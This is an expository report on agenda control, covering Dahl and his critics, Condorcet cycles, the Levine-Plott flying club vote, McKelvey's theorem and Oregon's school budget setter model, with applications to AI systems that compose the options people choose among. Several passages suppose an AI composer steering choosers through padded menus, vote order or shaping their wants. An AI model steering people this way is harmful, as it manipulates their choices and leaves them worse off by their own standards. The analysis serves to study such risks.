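# Agenda control when AI systems choose the options people decide among

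## What agenda control is and how to measure it

Agenda control is power over which options come up in a decision, in what order, and in what groups. A committee chair has it, as does a recruiter with a shortlist or a waiter who mentions two of the five desserts. None of them makes the final choice, but they affect it because nobody can pick an option they are never offered. Political scientists developed most of the ideas about agenda control in the second half of the twentieth century, for town councils, legislatures and local elections. The same ideas apply when an AI system supplies, filters or writes the options and a person picks one.

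### Three views of power

Ideas about agenda control grew out of a dispute over how researchers can tell who has power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do keep to the right, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who orders drivers to turn at a junction does have power over them if most would otherwise have gone straight.

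Dahl expressed this comparison as the difference between two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p2 the probability of the same response when A does not act. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is M = p1 − p2. Suppose a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. M is negative when A's act makes the response less likely, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

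Four years later, in *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied influence over decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in three fields: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. For each decision he worked out who had started a proposal that passed, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposal had failed. He then counted each person's successes and defeats, and treated whoever had the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in different fields, so he concluded that no single elite ran the town. According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, a later critic, Dahl's account of the 1950s was that the mayor and his aides started the new programmes and persuaded everyone else to support them, while downtown business could often block what hurt it but seldom started anything.

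Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a count like this includes only proposals that somebody made. People can also use power to keep a matter from coming up for decision at all, which is the second face of power. For example, Dahl had reported that New Haven's rich businessmen, whom he called the Economic Notables, mainly wanted low taxes, and that the mayor and the Board of Finance were their most effective means of holding spending down. But he did not study the Board's decisions or their effect on the schools. If nobody proposed a school plan because the money would never come, the count includes neither a success for the Notables nor a defeat for anyone else.

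A record without open conflict can mislead in other ways too. Mayor Richard Lee was good at guessing what a citizens' commission would support or reject, and the commission neither started nor vetoed any of his proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the same record fits a commission so powerful that Lee never dared bring it anything it would dislike. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) describe the opposite case, in which a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like. All of the bills will pass, but this would not show that he controls Congress. Political scientists call this tendency to adjust proposals to expected responses the rule of anticipated reactions. It can mislead researchers who study AI systems that propose options, because a high acceptance rate may mean either that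 the system steers the person or that it offers what the person already wanted.

A choice that nobody faces, because something kept the issue or the option off the agenda, is a non-decision. It does not take a plot. Bachrach and Baratz cite a study of a small town, "Springdale", where the school administrators had real grievances. But the town settled everything by unanimous vote, few of its leaders were professionals, and rural values ran strong, so the administrators kept their complaints to themselves. No one had ruled against them. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" for such a mix of values, rituals and rules that regularly favours some people at the expense of others. (Whether a researcher can observe something that did not happen became a dispute of its own, with Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), among the doubters; the case of air pollution in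 Gary, Indiana, takes it up.)

The sociologist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), thought that Bachrach and Baratz had also stopped short. They still required a conflict that researchers could find, if only in the grievances of people whom the system shuts out, and they presumed consensus where nobody complained. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power is to keep conflict from arising, which the powerful can do by shaping what other people want through control of information, the mass media and upbringing. This shaping of wants is the third face of power. People under it may accept their place because they cannot imagine another one.

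To call that harmful, Lukes needed a notion of people's "real interests", which may differ from what they say they want, and this part of his argument was weaker. The pluralist Nelson Polsby had already complained that an analyst who assigns interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Lukes held that evidence can support or refute claims about real interests. But in the book's 2005 edition, he conceded that power over people can be good for them (seat belts, teaching, parenting) and that a person's interests can conflict with each other, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* (2021).

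Baldwin also thinks the story of the three faces is unfair to Dahl. Dahl's 1957 definition already covers agenda control and the shaping of wants, since both are ways of getting people to do what they otherwise would not. Bachrach and Baratz never cite that article; they attack one of the six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. Lukes granted in 2015 that the definition is broad enough to include all three faces, but complained that it was too broad to have guided the New Haven research. Baldwin seems right on this point. The dispute was mostly about what to count, and Dahl's basic comparison, between what the same people do with and without A's act, works as well for a list of options as for a policeman's order.

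### Composer, chooser, menu, status quo

Four words will do for every case. The composer is the person, body or AI system that decides which options to show. The chooser is the person or group that makes the final choice among the options shown. The menu is the set of options that the composer puts before the chooser, out of all the feasible ones. The status quo is what happens if the chooser rejects everything on the menu. (Some writers call it the reversion point, which is the better name, because it need not resemble the present. A tenant who turns down every new lease on offer ends up without a flat.)

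Calling an AI system a composer leaves open who holds the power. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) suggests that the designers hold it if the system only carries out rules they wrote, or if they can effectively control it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs at a speed and scale they cannot effectively control, the system itself may hold power. Lazar separates three ways to exercise power over people: acting directly on how well their lives go, changing their options, and changing their beliefs and desires. Menus change people's options, and Lazar's examples include social networks that suggest whom to follow, advertisements that show a job opening to some people, and image generators that refuse a request. He adds that small effects on each person can add up to a large effect on the whole group. In an evenly split electorate, for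 example, someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of one per cent may decide the result.

This report adds two measures to the four words, to compare cases that researchers studied by very different methods. Reachable outcomes are those a composer can bring about by changing the menu but not the chooser. Chooser's loss is the gap, by the chooser's own standards, between the best feasible option and the one the chooser ends up with. Both measures are this report's own and don't come from Dahl or his critics.

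A composer may have wide power but cause little loss, if it can reach a dozen outcomes that the chooser likes about equally. Its power may also be narrow and the possible loss large, if it can reach only two outcomes and one is a disaster. Losses in different cases also can't be neatly added or ranked, for a reason that Dahl gave about power in general. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no way to say whether he or the police had more power without choosing a scale arbitrarily.

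### Five options and a veto

In a simple example, one chooser values five feasible options, A to E, at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1, and the status quo at 3. The chooser is consistent, meaning that these values stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The chooser takes the best option shown if it beats the status quo, and otherwise rejects them all. The composer knows the options, their values and how the chooser decides.

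Suppose first that the composer may show only one option. The chooser accepts A, B, C or D if it is offered alone, because each is worth more than the status quo. For example, the chooser accepts B because it is worth 8, more than the status quo's 3, and never gets to compare it with A, which is worth 10. The chooser refuses E, which is worth less than the status quo. The composer can therefore bring about any of the five options except E. The worst option the chooser will accept is D, at a loss of 10 − 4 = 6.

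A composer who wants no change can leave the chooser slightly worse off still by offering only E or nothing. The chooser then stays at 3, which is 7 below A. This is a small example of a non-decision, because the four options that would have improved on 3 never come up.

An obvious remedy is to require a longer menu. Requiring at least two options ends the deadlock, since any two of the five include one that beats the status quo, but it doesn't change which options can be chosen. A composer who wants D can pair it with E, which the chooser would never take, and the loss is still 6. Requiring three options rules out D, because only E is worse than D and the menu would have to include something the chooser prefers. The largest possible loss is then 4, when the composer shows C with D and E. Requiring four options reduces the largest loss to 2, and requiring all five reduces it to zero.

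In general, under a rule that requires k options, the composer needs k − 1 feasible options that the chooser likes less than the one the composer wants. The rule's protection therefore depends on how many such filler options exist. If there is a sixth feasible option, F, worth 0, the rule of three fails because D, E and F make a legal menu, from which the chooser takes D. An AI system can write new options with almost no effort, so when it is the composer, a screen with ten choices may offer no more protection than a screen with one.

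The right to refuse still guarantees this chooser at least the value of the status quo, here 3, but the menu determines where the chooser ends up between 3 and 10. If the status quo were worth 0, the chooser would accept E when the composer offered it alone, at a loss of 9. If the status quo were worth 7, the chooser would accept only A or B. The setter model, which explains the school budget votes in Oregon, rests on this relation between the value of the status quo and what the chooser will accept. The guarantee holds only if the chooser checks the options. People with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, may accept E and end up worse off than if nobody had offered them anything.

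The example leaves out the third face of power, which is control over what people want. Suppose the composer could persuade the chooser to value D at 11. The loss from D would be zero by the chooser's new standards, so the yardstick would register no harm. Both measures assume that the chooser's preferences are fixed, so they detect control over the options but not control over wants. An AI system that both selects and describes the options may have both kinds of control, and a study has to vary one while holding the other constant to tell which affected the choice.

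### When the chooser is a group

A group may not have the consistent ranking that the example assumes. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo must choose among X, Y and Z. Ann ranks them X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Cleo ranks them Z, X, Y. Ann and Cleo prefer X to Y, so X beats Y in a majority vote. Ann and Bob prefer Y to Z, so Y beats Z. But Bob and Cleo prefer Z to X, so Z beats X. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. None of the three options is a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

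Now suppose the composer holds the votes in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. To get X, the composer puts Y against Z first; Y wins, then loses to X. Starting with Z against X gives Y, and starting with X against Y gives Z. Showing every option fully protected the single chooser, but it doesn't protect this group, because the composer can decide the result through the order of the votes alone. This assumes that everyone votes honestly; voters who foresaw the plan could vote tactically and upset it. If there is a Condorcet winner and people vote honestly, it wins in any order, so a composer who dislikes it has to keep it off the menu.

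Reachable outcomes can be counted for a group as they can for one person. Chooser's loss is harder to measure, because a group with circular preferences has no best option to compare the outcome with. It makes sense to calculate the loss for each voter instead. For example, if X wins, Ann loses nothing and Bob gets his last choice.

The three cases from politics test how far an outcome can move while the choosers' preferences stay the same. A flying club's vote tests the effect of the order of the questions, school budgets in Oregon test the effect of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and air pollution in Gary tests the effect of silence. The other six cases, which range from a wildfire game to plans for AI to propose and people to choose, test how far the outcome moves when an AI system selects the options, and how much the person's power to refuse them limits the damage.

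## A flying club vote decided by the order of the questions

In the 1970s the lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of planes. Discussions had already cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the planes, and they took the chance they had to shape the agenda. They described what happened in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975) and again in the *Virginia Law Review* in 1977. They argued that the way an agenda groups the options strongly influences what a committee chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to predict.

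Members could not vote on a few hundred possible fleets pair by pair in one evening, so the agenda asked in turn how many planes the club should have, how many of them should be secondary planes (of a different type from the main one), and which type those should be. Each answer ruled out every fleet that didn't fit it. Levine and Plott had estimated the members' preferences beforehand, and they arranged the questions to favor the fleet they themselves wanted.

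Members voted 14 to 6 for seven planes. Thirteen voted for two secondary planes, and the club then split 10 to 10 over their type, so it ended up with a mixed fleet of seven. A different fleet was the Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

In an invented example, a flying club of 15 members chooses among three fleets: six planes of one type (Six), seven planes of one type (Seven), and seven planes of two types (Mixed).

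| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Six | Mixed | Seven |
| 5 | Seven | Six | Mixed |
| 6 | Mixed | Six | Seven |

Six beats Seven by 10 to 5 and beats Mixed by 9 to 6, so it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the composer wants Mixed and asks about size first. Members who vote sincerely, backing the side that includes their favourite without thinking further ahead, choose seven planes by 11 to 4, which eliminates Six. Mixed then beats Seven by 10 to 5. If the composer had first asked the same members, with the same rankings, whether the planes should all be alike, they would have said yes by 9 to 6, and Six would have won the next vote.

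Everyone ranks six first or second, but it loses because few rank it first. The question about size sets its four keenest supporters against the supporters of two other fleets at once. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives a more general result for procedures that take the options one at a time and ask whether to accept each one or go on to the rest. Sincere voters are certain to choose the Condorcet winner only if it comes last or next to last. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding an order that makes a chosen option win, if one exists, so someone setting the order who knows everyone's rankings can have a computer do the search.

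Rankings alone don't determine how members vote, though, because members may judge a group of options in different ways. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine allowed for three. Some people back the group that contains their favourite, some avoid the group that contains the option they like least, and others go by the average. If all 15 members of the invented club avoided their least favourite fleet, they would all answer "six planes" to the first question, since both fleets that anyone ranks last have seven. The same agenda that gave the composer Mixed would then unanimously give Six.

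The real club's chairman tried three other orders for the questions, and Levine and Plott used their theory to predict the outcome of each. These predictions are the weak part of the evidence because the club met once, with about 20 people voting, and the same members could not vote again under a different agenda. A reader who doubts the model has only the actual result, which a determined sceptic could attribute to luck.

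### Four agendas in the laboratory

Plott and Levine therefore ran a laboratory experiment, where they could set the voters' preferences. They had 21 people vote on five options and paid each person an amount that depended on which option won, so they knew each voter's ranking and didn't have to estimate it. They wrote four agendas, each meant to produce a particular result, and three of them did.

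The fourth failed after the participants held a straw vote, a show of preferences that doesn't count, and learned which option everyone liked least. People who know only their own payoffs have to guess how the others will vote. If a group of options includes a very bad one, they may vote against the whole group because they fear the bad option will win later, or because it lowers the group's average. Whoever sets the agenda can use a bad option in this way to steer people away from the other options in its group. This stops working once a straw vote shows that nobody wants the bad option, because voters can then judge the group by its other options.

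Theory supports the idea that this kind of information matters. In *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988) analysed committees whose members don't know each other's preferences. They found that a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best, and that straw polls can change the final outcome.

Forty years after the flying club, Plott helped design a method that stops members from learning too much. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, had groups of ten choose among fifteen options. An administrator, who had a preferred option and only partial knowledge of what the members wanted, split each group into two subcommittees. The administrator also decided which options each subcommittee would consider, who would chair it, and what it would get if it failed to agree. The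 whole group then voted between the two subcommittees' choices. The groups tended to choose the administrator's target, and participants thought the process was fair. The method depends on keeping the subcommittees apart so that members can't signal to each other or form coalitions. Plott and Merlob suggest that keeping members uninformed may be a key to success, and leave open how a group could protect itself.

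### McKelvey's theorem

The flying club had a Condorcet winner, and a composer still beat it. A group without one is far more exposed to agenda control. Ann, Bob and Cleo had no Condorcet winner among X, Y and Z, because X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Suppose we add an option W that all three rank immediately below Z. The rankings become X, Y, Z, W for Ann; Y, Z, W, X for Bob; and Z, W, X, Y for Cleo. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) uses these same rankings as its example.

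Suppose Z is the status quo and the composer wants W. The composer first proposes Y, which beats Z with the votes of Ann and Bob. The composer then proposes X, which beats Y with the votes of Ann and Cleo, and finally W, which beats X with the votes of Bob and Cleo. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, yet the group ends up with W, which all three like less than Z.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that groups are almost always open to control through the order of votes once the options differ in two or more respects. Suppose people are voting on where to build an airstrip, and each prefers sites closer to their own ideal spot on the map. Unless there is a site that no other can beat in a majority vote, which is very unlikely, a chain of majority votes can lead from any site to any other. In *General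 Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

The proof is long, but an example using mirror images shows why the result holds. In this example, three voters' ideal sites form an equilateral triangle, each 2 miles from the centre, and the airstrip starts at the centre. Its mirror image across the line through two of the ideal sites is just as far from those two sites as the airstrip is. A site slightly short of the mirror image is a little closer to both, so those two voters vote for it. Repeating this with each pair of voters in turn takes the airstrip to about 2, 3.5, 5.3 and 6.9 miles from the centre in the first four moves. By then it is nearly 5 miles or more from every ideal site, and all three voters would rather have it back at the centre.

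McKelvey's result depends on several assumptions, as Feld, Grofman and Miller pointed out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). The composer has to know everyone's preferences, voters have to support a proposal even if it is only a few yards better for them, and the composer can make any number of proposals, however far apart. The paper measures the composer's room for manoeuvre with a circle called the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal sites on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. In the airstrip example the yolk is 2 miles wide. One vote can move the airstrip outward by at most that width, so the composer needs at least four votes to get it 6.9 miles out. If the yolk were a tenth as wide, the composer would need at least 35. Moving the airstrip towards the centre is much easier, and Feld,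 Grofman and Miller expect that plausible agendas will mostly end up there.

The status quo's place in the voting order also matters. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on it last, so the winning option has to beat it. Ann, Bob and Cleo would unanimously keep Z if their last vote were between Z and W. Under that rule, the composer can do no better than to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of their favourite among the options that beat the status quo.

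### Voters who look ahead

Ann, Bob and Cleo took each vote as it came. Strategic voters, also called sophisticated voters, work out where each answer will lead and vote for the result they prefer. Suppose the three of them see the whole list, Y then X then W, before they start. W would beat X in the last vote but lose to Y or Z, so choosing X in the second vote would lead to W. A majority prefers both Y and Z to W, so X fails. The first vote therefore decides between Y and Z, and Y wins, even though the composer wanted W.

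A composer who likes W best, then X, Y and Z, can still do a little better by proposing X first and Y second. If voters reject X, they will end up with Y. Ann and Cleo prefer X to Y, so they pass X. But no list fixed in advance will produce W. Feld and his co-authors attribute the general result to Shepsle and Weingast, who proved in 1984 that strategic voters will never end up with an option that the status quo "covers". Z covers W because Z beats W and so does every option that beats Z.

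This reply to McKelvey became the conventional view, but it depends on the form of the agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) noted that the research behind it covered only amendment agendas, in which two options face each other and the winner meets the next one. Committees and legislatures, including Congress, often use other kinds. When they allowed every kind of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, they found that the people who compose agendas had more influence, even over strategic voters. The flying club's agenda was not an amendment agenda either, since its members voted on features that whole groups of fleets shared.

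Still, the club's Condorcet winner would probably have won if the members had looked ahead. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) restates a classical result that, when voters look ahead and there is a Condorcet winner, a composer can't change the outcome by changing the agenda. In the invented club, strategic members would see that choosing seven planes leads to Mixed, and they would vote for Six by 9 to 6. The real members must have lacked the foresight, or the knowledge of each other's tastes, to vote this way.

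Foresight helps much less when the composer can make up the agenda along the way. Ali and colleagues let the composer choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The number of votes is fixed, and the composer cannot make binding promises. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo start at Z with three votes left.

- With one vote left, the composer would replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W, because those are the best changes that would pass.
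- With two left, voters who are still at Z will end up with X, and voters who are at Y will end up with W.
- So with three left, accepting Y leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Bob and Cleo prefer W to X, and they accept.

All three can see W coming, and all three like it less than Z. They can't stay at Z, though, because everybody knows that Ann and Bob would abandon it for Y on the last vote. Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds of voting the composer always gets her favourite if, for every other option, there is one that both she and a majority like better. In the published version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), the theorem holds from any starting point, but it needs a deadline. Other researchers have found that the composer's power shrinks sharply where proposals can go on for ever.

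Laboratory experiments suggest that voters don't look very far ahead at first. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, found that committees began by voting one step at a time and became more strategic with experience. The committees learned more from meeting again with the same preferences than from being told how many voters of each type there were. The experiments in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also went against the common belief that strategic voting is everywhere. A flying club that replaces its fleet once in many years gets little practice at voting strategically.

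The order of votes can matter even when it wouldn't affect selfish, far-sighted voters. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three vote on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others, so selfish, far-sighted members would reject all three in any order. But members often supported early proposals in the hope that the beneficiary would return the favour, and chairs who could set the order mostly used it to help their own proposal. Members whose proposals came late punished the chair, but not enough to make this a bad strategy.

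### A group or one person

McKelvey's theorem applies to groups, because each step in his chain is supported by a different majority. One person with a consistent ranking who compares whole options and keeps the better one each time will finish with the best option they saw, whatever the order. For the same reason, the trap that Ali and colleagues describe does not arise for such a person. Results about Condorcet winners and straw votes also concern groups, so they are relevant to cases such as votes on statements written by AI.

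Grouping is different, because Plott and Levine's three rules describe how a single person judges a set of options. Suppose the composer first asks the chooser who values A to E at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1 to pick between two groups, A and E or B, C and D. Someone who picks the group with their favourite in it gets A. Someone who goes by the average picks the second group, at 6 against 5.5, and can then get B at best. Someone who avoids the worst option also picks the second group. If the next question is "B and D, or C?", that person picks C, which is worth 4 less to them than A.

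A shopping assistant that narrows a buyer's choice by asking questions puts people in much the same position, and a buyer who has not seen the products may not even know which group the favourite is in. Plott and Levine tested their rules on people voting in a group, so their results don't show whether real buyers lose much this way. For one person, the equivalent of the straw vote is a look at the full list before answering, and this chooser would then see A and take it.

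## School budget votes in Oregon: one proposal, take it or leave it

In the 1970s, school boards in Oregon put a single budget figure on the ballot, and voters in the district could only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built what is known as the setter model of votes like these. The composer (their "setter") makes one proposal, and if a majority rejects it, a status quo set beforehand by law takes effect. The composer wants the largest budget it can get. The motive need not be greed, since a school superintendent who sincerely believes in the schools will also put a high value on every extra dollar.

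Only the school board can propose a budget, so a voter who wants a smaller one can't reject the board's proposal and expect someone else to offer it. Local spending may therefore differ from what the median voter wants, the level at which as many people want more as want less. Economists had usually assumed the two would match. That is reasonable when two candidates compete for office, since the one whose promise is further from the median loses votes to the other.

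### Why a bad status quo helps the composer

Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is $10 million, and the voter considers budgets equally far from it equally bad, such as $7 million and $13 million. If the status quo is zero, the voter will accept a budget of up to $20 million, which is as far from the ideal as no budget at all. If the status quo is $6 million, the most the voter will accept is $14 million. In general, the limit is as far above the ideal as the status quo is below it. Once the status quo reaches $10 million, no larger budget can pass.

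| Status quo | Budget the district ends up with | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 |

The worse the status quo is for the voter, the more power the composer has. If the status quo is 0, the composer can pass any budget up to 20, and a budget of 20 leaves the voter no better off than having no schools at all. If the status quo is 9, the composer can only pass budgets between 9 and 11.

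The district in the last row can spend 12 without voter approval, yet it spends less and has happier voters than the district in the second row, which can spend only 6 without approval. Romer and Rosenthal concluded more generally that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without their consent, a result they admitted seems perverse.

Romer and Rosenthal saw the same logic outside schools. Suppose a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge and has to knock it down to build the new one. If a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on how bad the old one is. But the worse the old bridge, the bigger the new one voters will approve, and if the old one is bad enough, they will approve one that every voter thinks is too big. In 1976, Congress was considering a bill to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from zero every five years.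 Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could have the opposite effect, because an agency that proposes its own budget gains when the alternative is no money for something most people want to keep.

The model assumes that there is one vote, everyone turns out, and the composer knows what everyone wants. It also assumes a single deciding voter, but Romer and Rosenthal show that the deciding voter can change as the status quo changes and need not be the median one. The assumption that the composer always wants more spending matters less. If a board would ideally spend 13, it asks for 13 when the status quo is 0 or 6, and for 11 when it is 9.

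### Budgets tied to 1916

Oregon was a good place to test the model because of how its law set the fallback, meaning the amount a district could spend without a vote. Roughly, this was a base related to the district's budget in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year:

fallback in year t = base × 1.06^(t − 1916)

By 1971, each dollar of the base allowed about $25. A district that had spent little in 1916 still had little or no fallback, however many pupils it had gained since. Portland's fallback was so high that the board usually held no vote. Many other districts couldn't run their schools unless voters approved the budget, and in some, voters rejected it and the schools closed for several months.

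Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the school year 1971–72. Allowing for differences in income, tax cost and the number of pupils per household, they estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Boards just below that threshold proposed 14.3 per cent more than boards just above it, though the margin of error is wide, roughly 4 to 25 per cent. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, later summarised the difference found in the Oregon research as about 15 per cent. They added that districts that held no vote spent over 99 per cent of what they could spend without one, as a board that wants the largest budget would.

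So the effect is real but much smaller than in the table, where moving the status quo from 9 to 0 nearly doubles the budget. Above the threshold, proposals rose by about 1.8 per cent for each 10 per cent increase in the fallback, whereas the simple model predicts a fall. Once turnout is uncertain, the model makes no firm prediction about this. The Oregon figures are good evidence that the threat of closing the schools helped school boards get larger budgets, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model's curve.

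Voters also seem to have been wrong about the fallback. It included state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, more than the threshold by itself. With the aid counted, nearly every district was above the threshold, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if the aid didn't exist. Boards could therefore use the threat of closure even where the fallback would have kept the schools open, and the uncounted aid raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent. This is inferred from budgets, not from surveys of voters, but it suggests that a composer can gain when the status quo looks worse than it is.

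Rejecting a budget proposal usually gained voters little. State law let a board hold up to eight votes a year. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed the first proposal, 25 the second, 13 the third and 4 the fourth. After the 42 first-round defeats, 16 boards proposed exactly the same amount again, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues found no reliable evidence that boards learned from a defeat, though with so few repeat votes they could easily have missed it. They also cite a Michigan district where an identical proposal lost and then passed, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time.

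### New York and the safety net

In New York, a district whose budget failed could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open and paid the teachers, but the district might have to drop activities such as sports matches against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in 1975–76. Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 of them, and 60 ended up on a contingency budget. Those 60 didn't spend noticeably less than the others. This fits the model, in which the composer has little to threaten voters with when the fallback is good.

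The size of the majorities is another clue to what school boards wanted. A board that wants the largest budget it can get should win narrowly, while one that asks for what the median voter wants should usually win comfortably. On the first vote, the average share voting yes was 64 per cent in districts with under 3,000 pupils, 55 per cent in those with 3,000 to 6,000, and 50 per cent in larger ones. On the second vote, it was close to 50 per cent everywhere.

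Big districts probably did have somewhat more ambitious boards than small ones, since a district with 10,000 pupils spent nearly 10 per cent more per pupil than a similar one with 1,000. But people in a big district also disagree more about how much to spend, which narrows majorities whatever the board does. Romer and colleagues thought this disagreement explained most of the effect of district size.

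They found a clearer link between proposing too much and losing. When a board proposed 11 per cent more than was typical for similar districts, the expected yes vote fell from 53 per cent to just under 50. They also estimated that requiring a 60 per cent majority instead of a simple one would cut spending across the state by about 5 per cent, and that requiring two-thirds would cut it by 9 per cent. In the most affected district, the cuts would be 17 and 28 per cent.

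The most direct test came when Oregon changed its rule. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" gave each district a fallback of at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Before that, the fallback had often been zero or close to it. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared votes before and after the change and found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to get large budgets passed by threatening voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, because a district with a large 1916 budget may differ from its neighbours in other ways.

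The model also implies that a safety net of this kind doesn't undo earlier increases. If a low fallback had pushed a district up to 14 when its voters wanted 10, its fallback would now be 14, and only inflation would reduce the real value of that figure. The arrangement didn't last. In the 1990s Oregon's voters limited property taxes, and the state took over most of the cost of schools, according to a University of Oregon account.

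### Voters who don't know what is on offer

Romer and Rosenthal's voters know exactly what the board is proposing. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, asked what happens in a referendum if voters know the status quo but not the proposal. At first this makes things worse, because the composer in the setter model no longer has to propose something that a majority likes at least as much as the status quo. If voters can't see what is in the proposal, moderating it wins no extra votes, so the composer may as well propose its own ideal. People vote according to their guesses about what such composers usually want, and if they guess wrong, any outcome can win in a single vote.

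Voters can do better if they use easily noticed clues, such as the fact that somebody paid to put a proposal on the ballot. In California, the average successful sponsor spent $755,000 to qualify for the November 1988 ballot. A sponsor is unlikely to spend that much to change a policy slightly. Suppose the status quo is 6, and qualifying costs so much that only a change of 4 or more is worth it to the sponsor. Any proposal must then be 2 or lower, or 10 or higher. A voter whose ideal is 7 is at least 3 away from any such proposal but only 1 away from the status quo, so this voter can safely vote no without reading the proposal.

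An endorsement works similarly. If a group that voters trust reports that the proposal would raise spending, everyone who wants to spend less than the status quo should vote no. The group must be truthful and well informed, but it doesn't have to share these voters' views.

Lupia tested the first clue in laboratory elections. Without clues, 67 per cent of votes were the ones people would have cast with full information, and the option a fully informed majority would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections. When voters could see that the composer had paid to propose something, these figures rose to 73 per cent and 69 of 80. With full information, they were 95 per cent and 37 of 40. The clue improved election results much more than it improved individual votes, presumably because some of the remaining mistakes cancelled out.

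In a November 1988 exit poll, Lupia asked Californians about five competing measures on insurance reform. Voters who couldn't answer questions about the measures but knew where the prominent groups stood voted much like similar voters who could answer the questions.

This is a good reply to the worry that ignorant voters will pass anything, but it doesn't answer Romer and Rosenthal. Lupia counts an election as a success if the better of the two options on the ballot wins. A perfectly informed voter who wants 10 but must choose between a status quo of 0 and an offer of 20 still can't get 10. Lupia also assumes that voters know the status quo, and the Oregon estimates suggest that they may not. A trusted group that told people the schools would stay open after a "no" vote might have helped them more than one that explained the budget.

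### A composer who fears a veto

The other main reply drops the assumption that the composer knows the chooser's ideal. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021), the status quo is 0, the composer's ideal is 1, and the chooser's ideal is known only to the chooser. If the composer knew the chooser's ideal was 0.3, it would offer 0.6, as in the setter model. If it knew the ideal was 0.5 or more, it would offer 1. Because it doesn't know, it may offer 0.6 to a chooser whose ideal is 0.2 and have the offer vetoed.

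The composer can do better with a menu. It loses nothing by adding every option from 0.6 up to 1, since only people who want more than 0.6 would choose the extra ones. The effect of adding options below 0.6 is harder to judge. Some people who would have vetoed 0.6 would accept a lower option, but some who would have taken 0.6 would choose a lower one too.

Sometimes the best menu for the composer is the whole range from 0 to 1, which Kartik and colleagues call full delegation. Anyone whose ideal is in that range simply gets it, and the chooser's loss is zero. The exact condition needs some notation. Let F(v) be the probability that the chooser's ideal is at most v, and f(v) its density, meaning how common ideals near v are. Let u(a) be the composer's utility from outcome a. Let κ be the smallest value of −u''(a) between 0 and 1, which is larger for a composer whose utility curves more and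 who therefore dislikes risk more. Full delegation is best for the composer if

κF(v) − u'(v)f(v) increases as v goes from 0 to 1.

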